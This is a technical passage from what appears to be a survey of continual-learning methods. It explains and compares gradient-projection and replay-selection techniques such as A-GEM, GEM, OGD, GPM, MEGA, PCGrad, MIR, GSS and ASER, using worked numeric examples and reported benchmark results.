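This is GEM's problem with a single constraint, so the solution again has the form $z=g+v\,g_{\text{ref}}$ with $v\ge 0$. If $g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}\ge 0$, the plain step is allowed and $v=0$. Otherwise the nearest allowed vector lies on the boundary, where $z\cdot g_{\text{ref}}=0$. Substituting the form of $z$ gives $g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}+v\,g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}=0$, which determines $v$:

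$$z=g-\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

In the earlier example with $g=(3,5)$ and an old gradient of $(1,-4)$, the formula gives $v=17/17=1$ and the update $(4,1)$. A-GEM computes this with one extra backward pass and two inner products, without solving a quadratic program.

The length of $g_{\text{ref}}$ cancels out of the formula. If the network has almost memorised its stored examples, their gradient is tiny and its direction may be mostly noise, yet it constrains the update as strictly as a large gradient would. Length does matter when the stored examples' gradients are averaged into $g_{\text{ref}}$, because longer gradients have more influence on its direction. Tasks that the network has partly forgotten tend to have larger errors and so larger gradients, which probably protects them more.

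### Worst-case and average protection

In the running example, the new gradient is $g=(1,0)$ and the old gradients are $g_1=(-1,2)$ and $g_2=(1,0)$. If the memory batch represents both old tasks equally, the reference gradient is their average, $(0,1)$. Its inner product with $g$ is 0, so A-GEM takes the plain step, which raises the loss on the first old task by 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.1. GEM's step, $(0.8,\,0.4)$, would leave that loss unchanged.

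GEM's strictness can also be a disadvantage. With the third old gradient $g_3=(1,-3)$ from the previous section, the only update GEM allowed was zero. The average of the three old gradients is $(1/3,\,-1/3)$, which has a positive inner product of $1/3$ with $g$, so A-GEM takes the plain step again. The new loss falls by 0.1 and the average old loss by about 0.03, but the first old loss still rises by 0.1.

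Chaudhry and colleagues therefore expected GEM to forget less on its worst task and A-GEM to be more accurate on average. On Split CIFAR, worst-case forgetting on the stored images was 0.05 for GEM and 0.15 for A-GEM, while on test images it was 0.14 and 0.15. GEM's separate constraints thus protected the stored images but gave almost no extra protection to new images from the same tasks. Each constraint was based on only 65 stored images, or 13 per class.

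The evidence for better average accuracy is also weak. A-GEM was 1.1 points ahead of GEM on Split CIFAR and 0.4 points behind on Permuted MNIST, and accuracy varied by about a point between runs on Split CIFAR. The table includes some of the other methods they tested, with one pass over the data, 17 tasks and five runs for most methods:

| Method | Permuted MNIST accuracy | Split CIFAR accuracy | Permuted MNIST forgetting | Split CIFAR forgetting |
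|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 47.9% | 42.9% | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 68.3% | 42.4% | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Progressive networks | 93.5% | 59.2% | 0 | 0 |
| GEM | 89.5% | 61.2% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| S-GEM | 88.2% | 56.2% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 62.3% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Joint training | 95.3% | 68.3% | – | – |

Progressive networks add new layers for each task and freeze the old ones, so they cannot forget. They ran out of memory on two harder benchmarks that used larger networks, but A-GEM still worked. On Split CUB, which divides 200 bird species into 20 tasks, A-GEM scored 62.0%, against 54.3% without protection against forgetting. On Split AWA, which covers 50 kinds of animal, it scored 44.0% against 30.3%, but joint training reached 64.8%.

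S-GEM (Stochastic GEM) uses less compute than GEM by checking only one randomly chosen earlier task per step. In the example with two old tasks, it would take GEM's step when it drew task 1 and the plain step when it drew task 2, so the loss on task 1 would rise by 0.05 per step on average. The chance of drawing the one task that needs protection shrinks as tasks accumulate, which may explain why S-GEM forgot twice as much as GEM on Split CIFAR. A-GEM's average includes examples from most tasks at every step.

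A large reference batch may have helped A-GEM in this comparison. On Split CIFAR the batch held up to 1,300 images. Storing 65 images for each of 20 tasks would give the same number, so the random batch could cover the whole memory. In a later comparison with batches of only 256, A-GEM scored 61.3%, which is about the same as its score here, given the variation between runs.

A single constraint can fail badly when the old data are diverse. In the language-model experiments of Ma and colleagues described earlier, one average constraint on Adam's update protected far fewer old answers than a separate constraint for each kind of old question.

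### How often the constraints act

GEM corrects a step if it would harm any earlier task, which becomes more likely with each new task. If each of 19 constraints independently had a 20% chance of being violated, about 99% of steps ($1-0.8^{19}$) would violate at least one. Chaudhry and colleagues found that as the number of tasks grew, GEM violated its constraints at almost every step, while A-GEM's violation rate levelled off at a much lower value.

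A-GEM's constraint is violated less often than GEM's, so A-GEM needs less computation but also uses its memory less. When $g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}\ge 0$, the stored examples have no influence on the update. A-GEM also has no equivalent of GEM's constant $\gamma$, which adds training on the memory to every corrected step. It therefore learns from its stored examples only enough to cancel a predicted increase in their average loss. Later comparisons with random replay, which trains on the memory at every step, suggest that this is a weakness.

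### Forbidding all movement along old directions

GEM and A-GEM use inequality constraints, so an update may lower the old loss. Orthogonal gradient descent, or OGD, uses equality constraints instead. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, propose to keep the network's outputs on old examples the same. At the end of each task, OGD computes the gradient of the correct class's score for a sample of examples. It turns these gradients into a set of perpendicular directions $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and removes every component along them from later updates:

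$$z=g-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g\cdot v_i}{v_i\cdot v_i}\,v_i$$

Suppose OGD has stored only the direction $v_1=(1,0)$ and the new gradient is $g=(-1,0)$. A plain gradient step moves against $g$, which raises the old example's correct score and so tends to lower its loss. A-GEM would allow a step that lowers the old loss, but OGD's update is $(0,0)$ because it removes all movement along $v_1$, whether helpful or harmful.

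OGD uses score gradients because the loss gradients of well-learned examples are too small to indicate what to preserve, whereas their score gradients need not be small. On Split MNIST with a separate output layer for each task, average accuracy over the five tasks was 98.8% for OGD, 93.5% for A-GEM and 94.3% for plain training. The loss gradients on earlier tasks were probably very small there, which would explain why A-GEM did no better than plain training. On five Permuted MNIST tasks, however, OGD and A-GEM performed about equally well.

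OGD stores gradients instead of old images, which helps with privacy but takes up much more space. Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 gradients per task for their MNIST networks. Each gradient had one entry per parameter, or about 90,000 numbers, while an MNIST image has 784. OGD also never recomputes these gradients, so it relies on the parameters staying close to where they were at the end of the old task. With large learning rates, OGD sometimes did worse than A-GEM.

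Gradient projection memory (GPM) needs less storage and tolerates larger steps. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from the fact that a layer's weight gradient is the product of an error vector and the layer's input, so the gradient always lies in the space that the inputs span. After each task, GPM passes a sample of examples through the network and collects the inputs to each layer. It then uses singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much of the data they account for, and stores the few needed to account for a chosen share, such as 95%.

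If the columns of $M$ are the stored directions for a layer, GPM replaces the gradient $G$ of its weights by

$$G-G\,MM^{\top}$$

Any old input $x$ in the span of the stored directions satisfies $MM^{\top}x=x$, so a projected gradient step changes the layer's output on $x$ by $-\eta\,(Gx-Gx)=0$. This holds for steps of any length because the layer multiplies its input by the weights, so its output is linear in them. If every layer's old inputs lie in the span of its stored directions, the output of the shared layers on the old data doesn't change. In practice the directions cover only part of the inputs, so some interference remains.

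On ten Permuted MNIST tasks with five passes each, GPM reached 93.9% accuracy, against 83.6% for A-GEM, 83.4% for GEM and 82.6% for OGD. It used about 400 times less memory than OGD and stored no images. GPM also had almost no forgetting on Split CIFAR, but its backward transfer was never clearly positive, as expected from a method that also blocks improvement on earlier tasks. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that replaying data works better than GPM when the network has to distinguish the classes of all tasks without task labels.

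Both methods also leave less room for learning with each task. After five unrelated image datasets, GPM had already blocked 78% of the gradient space, and once it blocks everything, the network cannot learn anything new. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) adds that orthogonal methods struggle especially when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. The new task then needs the same directions that are blocked to protect the old tasks.

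### Selective projection

Recent methods try to avoid this loss of capacity by projecting only part of the gradient or only some updates. *SLE-FNO* (2026) tested OGD on Fourier neural operators, which learn to approximate solutions of physical equations. Storing full gradients exhausted the GPU's memory, and exact projection made training too rigid. Its version keeps at most 32 directions per layer and removes only a fraction of the gradient's component along each, which permits some interference so that the model can learn better.

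Singh and colleagues instead choose how to handle each update separately for each layer. Their method, SFAO (Selective Forgetting-Aware Optimization), computes the largest cosine between the new gradient and a random sample of stored gradients. If this cosine exceeds an upper threshold, SFAO takes the plain gradient step. If it falls below a lower threshold, SFAO skips the step. In between, SFAO removes all components of the new gradient along the stored gradients, as OGD does.

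The largest cosine is a poor test for conflict. In the running example, the cosines between $g$ and the old gradients are $-0.45$ and 1. SFAO accepts the plain step because the largest cosine is 1, but the step raises the first old loss by 0.1. Singh and colleagues argue that the worst sampled cosine is non-negative for every accepted step, but a test for harm would need the smallest cosine, and SFAO uses the largest. Sampling makes SFAO accept fewer steps but does not fix this problem.

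The main benefit they measured was lower storage. On five Permuted MNIST tasks, SFAO stored 155 megabytes of gradients and OGD stored 7,278. Accuracy was 79.3% for OGD and between 76.1% and 78.9% for SFAO, depending on the threshold. On Split MNIST, average accuracy over the tasks was 80.5% for SFAO, 68.0% for OGD and 75.7% without protection. Synaptic intelligence, which penalises changes to important parameters and stores no gradients, reached 97.0% in the same test. Farajtabar and colleagues reported 98.8% for OGD on Split MNIST with a different network and longer training, so these methods are evidently sensitive to the setup.

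*Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026) tries to recover the improvement on old tasks that orthogonal methods give up. It uses prompts, small sets of trainable parameters that each belong to one task. While learning a new task, it selects earlier prompts that are likely to benefit, removes the components of the new gradient that matter for the old task, and updates the prompts with the rest. Without that removal, the updates had noisy and inconsistent effects on earlier tasks. Other work from the same year, such as *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (2026), applies constraints inside the small trainable adapters of language models.

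### Weighting the two gradients

MEGA, short for mixed stochastic gradient, has no constraint. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, observe that A-GEM and many alternatives can be written as

$$z=\alpha_1\,g+\alpha_2\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

A-GEM always uses $\alpha_1=1$, and its $\alpha_2$ is zero unless the gradients conflict. Neither weight depends on how well the network is doing on the new or old data. MEGA-I, the simpler of the two versions of MEGA, sets $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=\ell_{\text{ref}}/\ell_{\text{new}}$, the loss on the memory batch divided by the loss on the new batch. If the new loss falls below a small threshold, MEGA-I trains on the memory alone.

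MEGA-II turns the new gradient towards the reference gradient without changing its length. It chooses the direction that maximises the sum of the update's cosines with the two gradients, with each cosine weighted by the corresponding loss. MEGA-II did better than MEGA-I when each task had only 200 to 600 images. Guo and colleagues explain that the new loss and its gradient stay large when a task is hard to learn, so the new gradient dominates the mixture in MEGA-I.

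Both versions store the same examples as A-GEM. On Split CIFAR, MEGA-I and MEGA-II both scored 66.1%, and A-GEM scored 61.3%. MEGA-I with both weights fixed at 1 scored 64.7%. On Split CUB, MEGA-I scored 79.7%, or 79.4% with equal weights, and A-GEM scored 61.8%. Most of MEGA-I's advantage over A-GEM therefore came from using the memory gradient at every step, and weighting by loss added relatively little.

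MEGA-I can raise the old loss, even to first order. With $g=(1,0)$ and a single old gradient $g_1=(-1,2)$, A-GEM's weight on the old gradient is 0.2, just enough to cancel the conflict. MEGA-I protects the old task here only if the old loss is at least a fifth of the new one. When the old loss is very low, MEGA-I allows some forgetting to learn faster.

### Projecting gradients of tasks trained together

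PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients) is for multi-task learning, where data from all the tasks are available at once. It therefore needs no memory of old examples. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, compute one gradient per task and compare each with the others in random order. If a gradient $g_i$ conflicts with another task's gradient $g_j$, PCGrad applies the same formula as A-GEM:

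$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{g_j\cdot g_j}\,g_j$$

PCGrad treats all tasks alike and trains on all of them, using the sum of their altered gradients as the update. A-GEM alters only the new task's gradient and uses the gradient from old tasks only as a constraint.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues expect conflict between task gradients to cause harm when it coincides with high curvature and gradients of very different sizes. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the real gain smaller and the real harm greater than the first-order estimates. They do not consider conflict alone harmful, because the average of the task gradients is the correct direction for lowering the average loss.

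On CIFAR-100, with its 20 broad groups of classes as tasks, a single network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, PCGrad solved all ten tasks in the smaller benchmark and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. A single policy trained on all the tasks without PCGrad learned fewer than half of them in both benchmarks.

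PCGrad removes conflicts one at a time, so with more than two tasks, removing one conflict can create another. GEM avoids this by solving for all constraints together. Suppose PCGrad checks $g=(1,0)$ against the gradients $(-1,2)$ and $(1,-3)$ in that order. The projections give $(0.8,\,0.4)$ and then $(0.84,\,0.28)$, which conflicts with $(-1,2)$ again. In the opposite order, the result is $(0.8,\,0.4)$, which conflicts with $(1,-3)$. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for lacking a clear objective at each step and notes that its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks.

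CORD, a recent method for training language-model agents, combines features of A-GEM and PCGrad. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORD*, train an agent on two objectives at once: rewards for completing tasks, and distillation from a teacher that sees extra instructions. CORD leaves one chosen gradient intact, projects the other against it if they conflict, and adds the two. The table compares the methods on a single pair of gradients, $g=(1,0)$ for the new data and $(-1,2)$ for the old, at a learning rate of 0.1:

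| Rule | Update | Change in new loss | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step | $(1,\,0)$ | $-0.1$ | $+0.1$ |
| A-GEM | $(0.8,\,0.4)$ | $-0.08$ | $0$ |
| Sum of both gradients | $(0,\,2)$ | $0$ | $-0.4$ |
| MEGA-I, old loss a quarter of the new | $(0.75,\,0.5)$ | $-0.075$ | $-0.025$ |
| PCGrad | $(0.8,\,2.4)$ | $-0.08$ | $-0.4$ |
| CORD, protecting the new gradient | $(1,\,2)$ | $-0.1$ | $-0.3$ |
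| CORD, protecting the old gradient | $(-0.2,\,2.4)$ | $+0.02$ | $-0.5$ |

The updates have different lengths, so curvature affects the longer ones more. The last row also shows that protecting one objective can make the other worse, even after projection.

Yu, Wang and colleagues found negative cosines in 48.2% of the gradient pairs they logged in one set of runs on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They then added CORD to three existing training recipes for a 3-billion-parameter language model, always protecting the reward gradient. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, success rose from 76.4% to 77.9%, from 65.0% to 80.9% and from 73.8% to 77.7%. On WebShop, two recipes improved by 3.6 and 3.9 points and the third fell by 0.3. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gains may be noise. The optimiser was AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the projected gradient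 again differs from the actual step.

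## MIR: replaying the examples a new update would harm most

GEM and A-GEM use stored examples to correct the update from the new batch. MIR trains on stored examples, as random replay does, but it chooses the ones whose loss the new batch's update would increase most. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019) argue in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval* that when only a few examples can be replayed, random choice wastes some of the replay on examples whose loss the update would leave unchanged or lower.

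### A trial step and a real step

For each new batch, MIR does the following:

1. It takes a virtual update, which is one gradient step on the new batch alone, and keeps the resulting parameters $\theta^v$ next to the current parameters $\theta$.
2. It draws $C$ candidates at random from the memory.
3. It computes the loss of each candidate at $\theta$ and at $\theta^v$. The score is the loss after the virtual update minus the loss before it.
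4. It picks the $b$ candidates with the highest scores.
5. It discards $\theta^v$, returns to $\theta$, and takes one real step on the new batch and the chosen examples together.

The memory then takes in the new batch by reservoir sampling. If $g$ is the gradient of the new batch and $\ell_x$ the loss on a stored example $x$, the score is

$$s(x)=\ell_x(\theta^v)-\ell_x(\theta),\qquad \theta^v=\theta-\eta\,g.$$

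MIR takes the same kind of actual update step as random replay. The only difference is how it chooses the stored examples. It does not compute gradient inner products or project gradients.

In their experiments, Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues used batches of ten new examples and replayed ten stored examples with each. They tried drawing 50, 100 and 150 candidates from memory, as well as 30, and settled on 50. A small candidate set reduces computation and adds variety, since each step searches a different part of the memory. It also makes the selection less extreme than the method's name suggests, because MIR picks the ten most harmed examples from the 50 candidates, not from the whole memory. With 1,000 stored examples, a set of 50 includes at least one of the ten that the update would harm most only about 40% of the time.

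MIR replays $b$ examples even when every score is negative, meaning the new batch would help all the candidates. In that case, A-GEM would take the plain step and leave its memory unused.

### How the score relates to the inner product

The earlier second-order estimate of the change in an old loss applies directly to MIR's score:

$$s(x)\approx-\eta\;g\cdot g_x+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}H_x\,g,$$

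where $g_x$ is the gradient of the stored example and $H_x$ the Hessian of its loss. For a short step, the score is therefore the gradient inner product multiplied by $-\eta$. MIR measures the change over a whole step, while an inner product extrapolates it from the starting point.

To first order, a stored example's MIR score depends on both the direction and the length of its gradient $g_x$. If the new gradient is $(1,0)$, a stored gradient of $(-1,2)$ outranks one of $(-0.5,0)$, although the second points in exactly the opposite direction to the new one. *Balanced Gradient Sample Retrieval for Enhanced Knowledge Retention in Proxy-based Continual Learning* (Xu, Wasilewski and Krawczyk, 2024) derives the first-order term but concludes that the highest-scoring examples have the gradients most misaligned with the new one, which leaves out the effect of length.

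The finite difference has two advantages over the inner products. It includes curvature, so in the earlier example with the old loss $5\theta^2$, MIR's score would be the true rise of 0.04, whereas the inner product predicted a fall. It also requires only each candidate's loss at two sets of parameters, rather than a separate gradient for each candidate.

However, MIR computes its scores for a step that it never takes. If the real step follows the average gradient of ten new and ten replayed examples, it consists of half the virtual update plus half a step on the replayed examples. To first order, the new batch then does only half the harm that the scores indicate. The replayed examples can also harm other stored examples, and the scores don't include this harm.

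### What MIR does in the running example

In the running example, the new gradient is $g=(1,0)$, the two old gradients are $g_1=(-1,2)$ and $g_2=(1,0)$, and the learning rate is 0.1. The virtual update is the plain step, so the scores are $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. If MIR can replay one example, it picks example 1. The real step then follows the average $\left((1,0)+(-1,2)\right)/2=(0,1)$. The table compares this with the other possible choices, using first-order changes in the losses:

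| Replayed | Update | New loss | Old loss 1 | Old loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(1,\,0)$ | $-0.1$ | $+0.1$ | $-0.1$ |
| Example 1 (MIR) | $(0,\,1)$ | $0$ | $-0.2$ | $0$ |
| Example 2 | $(1,\,0)$ | $-0.1$ | $+0.1$ | $-0.1$ |
| Both | $(1/3,\,2/3)$ | $-0.033$ | $-0.1$ | $-0.033$ |

With MIR, the first old loss falls by 0.2 instead of rising by 0.1, but the network doesn't learn the new example in that step. This is because the first entries of the two gradients cancel, and the new loss depends only on that entry. GEM's update of $(0.8,\,0.4)$ would have lowered the new loss by 0.08 and left the first old loss unchanged. The results differ because MIR, like random replay, gives the replayed examples a fixed weight.

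The delay is temporary, because the gradient of example 1 shrinks as the network relearns that example. Once the gradient has halved to $(-0.5,1)$, the average becomes $(0.25,\,0.5)$ and the new loss falls by 0.025 per step. MIR can therefore slow learning on a new task for as long as that task conflicts strongly with stored examples.

Random replay would pick either example with equal probability, so each of the three losses would fall by 0.05 on average. MIR reduces the total loss more, by 0.2 instead of 0.15, but the entire reduction is on one example.

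MIR doesn't guarantee that the chosen example's loss won't rise, either. Suppose an old example has the small gradient $(-0.1,\,0)$. The plain step would raise its loss by 0.01. MIR correctly identifies this conflict, but replaying the example changes the update to $(0.45,\,0)$, which still raises its loss by 0.0045 because its gradient is too small to outweigh the new one.

### Comparing with the best loss so far

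A score that measures the increase in loss over a single step can miss slow forgetting. Suppose the loss on one stored example was once 0.10, has gradually risen to 0.80, and would reach 0.85 after the virtual update. The loss on another example is at its lowest so far, 0.20, and would rise to 0.40. The one-step scores are 0.05 and 0.20, so MIR would rank the second example higher, although the network has forgotten the first one much more.

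Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues therefore also tested a score that uses the best loss observed so far, $\ell^*_x$:

$$s_{\text{best}}(x)=\ell_x(\theta^v)-\min\left(\ell_x(\theta),\,\ell^*_x\right)=s(x)+\max\left(0,\;\ell_x(\theta)-\ell^*_x\right)$$

As the second form shows, this score is the forgetting so far plus the predicted harm from the next step. The score is 0.75 for the first example and 0.20 for the second, which reverses the ranking. To compute it, MIR has to store one extra number per example, which it updates only when the example is among the candidates. With 50 candidates from a memory of 1,000, each example is a candidate once every 20 steps on average.

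If past forgetting is much larger than the harm from one step, the best-loss ranking barely depends on the new batch, and MIR mostly replays the examples the network has already forgotten most. In validation runs, the best-loss score did better than the one-step score on the two MNIST benchmarks but worse on CIFAR-10.

### The original results

Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues tested MIR with a shared classifier and a single pass over the data. Both MIR and random replay used reservoir sampling and replayed ten examples per new batch of ten. The MNIST benchmarks had 1,000 training images per task and a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. Split CIFAR-10 had five tasks of two classes with 9,750 images each. The table gives percentages averaged over 15 to 20 runs:

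| Benchmark | Stored per class | Accuracy, random replay | Accuracy, MIR | Forgetting, random replay | Forgetting, MIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 50 | 82.1 | 87.6 | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| Permuted MNIST | 50 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 20 | 27.5 | 29.8 | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 50 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 35.4 | 30.2 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.3 | 47.6 | 23.3 | 17.4 |
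| Split miniImageNet | 100 | 24.7 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 18.0 |

The gains on Split MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with larger memories are several times the reported uncertainty of 0.7 to 1.9 points. The gain is small on Permuted MNIST, where the inputs of different tasks overlap little and probably few examples conflict strongly.

MIR's gain on CIFAR-10 was smallest with the smallest memory, which held only 200 images. The network probably memorised them, so choosing carefully among them helped less.

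On miniImageNet, MIR reduced forgetting by 5.5 points but raised accuracy by only 0.5, which is less than the uncertainty of 0.6 to 0.7. Adding forgetting back to the final accuracy gives a rough estimate of how well the network had once performed on each task, about 48% with random replay and 43% with MIR. So the network trained with MIR apparently learned less, though it also forgot less, as in the running example. This benchmark needed three updates per batch, because random replay with a single update reached only 17%.

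On CIFAR-10, random replay scored lower than MIR even when it made more updates per batch. With 100 stored examples per class, random replay scored 42.4% with five updates per batch, while MIR scored 47.6% with one and 49.3% with five.

GEM did about as well as MIR on Split MNIST, with 86.3%. On CIFAR-10 with 100 stored examples per class, GEM scored only 17.5%, slightly below the 18.4% of a network with no protection against forgetting. Joint training on shuffled data in one pass scored 60.8%, so MIR was still far from solving the problem.

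Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues also found smaller gains from MIR on CIFAR-10 when each task had only 1,000 images, and they suggest that MIR helps more in harder settings. At ten images per batch, these shorter tasks allow 100 updates each instead of 975, so forgetting has less time to build up. The comparison may also favor MIR because it had more settings to tune than random replay. They used validation runs to choose both the number of candidates and the score.

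### Generated and compressed examples

Generative replay trains a second network to produce imitations of old examples, so it stores no images. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues adapted MIR to it by searching for the imitations that the new batch would harm most. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, which encodes images as short vectors and decodes vectors back into images. Starting from the encodings of the new batch, the search takes a few gradient steps towards vectors whose decoded images would get very different predictions after the virtual update. It penalises images for which an earlier copy of the classifier gives uncertain predictions, and it keeps the vectors apart. That copy also labels the imitations. A similar search finds examples for retraining the generator. In one case, the digit 9 in the new batch led to imitations of 4 and 7, which resemble 9.

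The method raised accuracy from 79.3% to 82.1% on Split MNIST and from 79.7% to 80.4% on Permuted MNIST, where it beat every method that stored images. In a separate ablation on Split MNIST, the full method scored 83.0% and ordinary generative replay 80.0%. Removing the search for the generator's own examples lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, and removing the search for the classifier's examples lowered it by 1.3. Removing the penalty on unsure predictions lowered it to 78.3%, below ordinary generative replay. Much of the benefit therefore depended on avoiding ambiguous images, which a search for large changes in prediction would tend to find without the penalty.

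The generator was not good enough for CIFAR-10, so Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues stored compressed versions of real images instead, at about a tenth of the usual size. Because only the old images were reconstructions, the classifier could learn to assign every real image to the newest classes. They solved this by passing the new images through the same compression. MIR then had almost the same accuracy as choosing replay examples at random but much less forgetting, as on miniImageNet.

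### Using gradient directions to choose what to store

MIR chooses which examples to replay and leaves storage to reservoir sampling. GSS (gradient-based sample selection) chooses which examples to store and replays them at random. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (Aljundi, Lin et al., 2019) starts from GEM's constraints but imposes one for every past example instead of one per task. A memory of $M$ examples keeps only $M$ of these constraints, so it permits some updates that the full set would forbid. GSS looks for the $M$ examples whose constraints permit the smallest region of updates, on the reasoning that this region is closest to the one the full set permits.

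The size of such a region is hard to compute in many dimensions. Aljundi, Lin and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of the cosines between the stored gradients:

$$\min_{\mathcal M}\ \sum_{i,j\in\mathcal M}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\mathcal M|=M$$

This is the same as maximising the variance of the gradient directions, so GSS amounts to storing a diverse set of examples. In a test with random vectors in 200 dimensions, the sum and the size of the region rose and fell together.

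In two dimensions, two gradients that form an angle of $a$ degrees leave $180-a$ degrees of permitted directions. The GEM example has three old gradients, $(-1,2)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,-3)$. If the memory has two slots, storing the first two leaves 63 degrees, storing the last two leaves 108, and storing $(-1,2)$ and $(1,-3)$ leaves only 8. GSS would choose that last pair, but an update that satisfies both stored constraints can still raise the loss on the example left out. The update $(-1,-0.4)$ does this to the example with gradient $(1,0)$.

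Solving the selection problem exactly requires gradients for every stored example and becomes slow as the memory grows, so Aljundi, Lin and colleagues also propose a greedy version. When a new example arrives, GSS compares its gradient with those of ten random stored examples. The new example's score $c$ is the largest of the ten cosines plus one, so a high score means that the memory already contains something similar. Once the memory is full, GSS discards the new example unless $c<1$, which means that its gradient conflicts with all ten sampled gradients. If $c<1$, GSS draws a stored example $i$ with probability proportional to that example's score $c_i$ and replaces it with probability $c_i/(c_i+c)$. For instance, with a stored score of 1.2 and a new score of 0.8, the replacement happens 60% of the time.

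With one comparison per new example, GSS's accuracy on Split MNIST was only 67.3%, because the estimates were noisy and too many new examples replaced old ones. If GSS makes too many comparisons, it rejects most new examples and the early tasks dominate the memory.

Aljundi, Lin and colleagues report large gains for greedy GSS over random selection, but their random baseline was weak. With 300 stored images on Split MNIST, greedy GSS scored 82.6% and the baseline scored 37.5%. At each step, the baseline kept a random selection from the memory and the new batch combined, which quickly pushes out old examples. On CIFAR-10, its final memory of 1,000 images contained 849 from the last task and 24 from the first three together. Reservoir sampling avoids this problem. In the MIR experiments, it reached 82.1% on Split MNIST with 500 stored images and random replay. This is close to the 84.8% that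 greedy GSS reached with the same number of images, although the networks and numbers of updates differed.

In the more informative comparison, Aljundi, Lin and colleagues made one of the five MNIST tasks ten times as large as the others, with 2,000 images against 200. Reservoir sampling reproduces this imbalance in the buffer, so each small task gets about 21 of the 300 slots. Reservoir sampling reached an average accuracy of 69.1%, compared with 78.0% for greedy GSS and 76.5% for the exact version. GSS does not need to know where one task ends and the next begins.

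The advantage did not carry over to harder, balanced benchmarks. In *Online Class-Incremental Continual Learning with Adversarial Shapley Value* (2020), Shim, Mai and colleagues tested GSS on CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images. It scored 15.9%, while random replay with reservoir sampling scored 20.1%. On miniImageNet, the scores were 12.5% and 16.5%.

The examples GSS stores can be used either to constrain updates or for replay. On Split MNIST with 200 training images per task and 100 stored images, treating every stored image as a separate constraint gave 76.3% accuracy, and replaying them gave 71.3%. With 200 stored images, the figures were 83.4% and 78.9%. Constraints gave higher accuracy with the same memory size, but solving them took so much longer that Aljundi, Lin and colleagues chose replay with a larger memory for their main experiments.

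Mislabelled examples are a risk for both GSS and MIR. Nguyen and colleagues found that the gradients of such examples oppose those of correct ones, which makes them diverse by GSS's criterion. If a mislabelled example enters the memory, correct new examples will keep raising its loss, so MIR is likely to keep replaying it. Aljundi, Lin and colleagues explicitly exclude outliers from their analysis.

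### Later rules for choosing what to replay

MIR scores each candidate separately, so the ten examples it picks can be nearly the same. If their gradients are identical, replaying all ten has the same effect as replaying one with ten times the weight. Shim and colleagues plotted the features of stored CIFAR-100 images and found that MIR picked seemingly redundant examples from a single class.

Their alternative, ASER (Adversarial Shapley Value Experience Replay), selects examples that are close to the new batch in feature space but have different labels, along with examples typical of the stored data. According to the last-layer formula, the first kind should interfere most, but ASER finds them from features and labels alone, without a virtual update.

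ASER measures both qualities with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The players are candidate examples, and the gain is the correct classification of another example by its $K$ nearest neighbours. Suppose $K=1$, the example to classify belongs to class A, and there are three candidates, of which the nearest belongs to class B and the other two to class A. The Shapley values are $-2/3$ for the nearest candidate and $+1/3$ for each of the others. They add up to zero because the three together classify the example incorrectly. A candidate with a different label from the example never has a positive value, and its value is most negative when it is close to the example.

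ASER's score is the candidate's average value for a class-balanced sample of the memory minus its average value for the new batch. A candidate scores high if it helps classify old examples correctly and makes new ones harder to classify. A related rule decides which examples to store.

With 1,000 stored images on CIFAR-100, ASER scored 14.0%, while random replay and MIR both scored 11.2%. With 5,000, ASER led MIR by only half a point, 21.7% to 21.2%. Because ASER changed both storage and retrieval, these figures don't isolate the effect of its retrieval rule. According to *TypiCore* (2026), ASER also achieved state-of-the-art results on a benchmark for learning classes of time series one group after another.

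Xu and colleagues questioned the central idea of MIR more directly by testing its opposite. Their inverse MIR replays the candidates whose loss the virtual update would lower most. They used a method that compares each image with a learned vector for every class, with 10,000 stored images and 50 passes over each task:

| Replayed examples | CIFAR-100 accuracy | miniImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
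| Random | 47.63% | 46.19% |
| Most harmed (MIR) | 49.08% | 47.04% |
| Most helped (inverse MIR) | 49.09% | 47.08% |
| Half of each | 49.96% | 47.91% |

MIR and its opposite did equally well, although the opposite should do worse than random replay if MIR worked only by repairing predicted harm. Both may do well because they select examples with large gradients, since an inner product can be strongly positive or negative only if the gradients are large. The two rules may therefore replay the examples with the most left to learn. Xu and colleagues instead stress diversity and found that a mixture of the two rules retrieved more varied examples than either rule alone.

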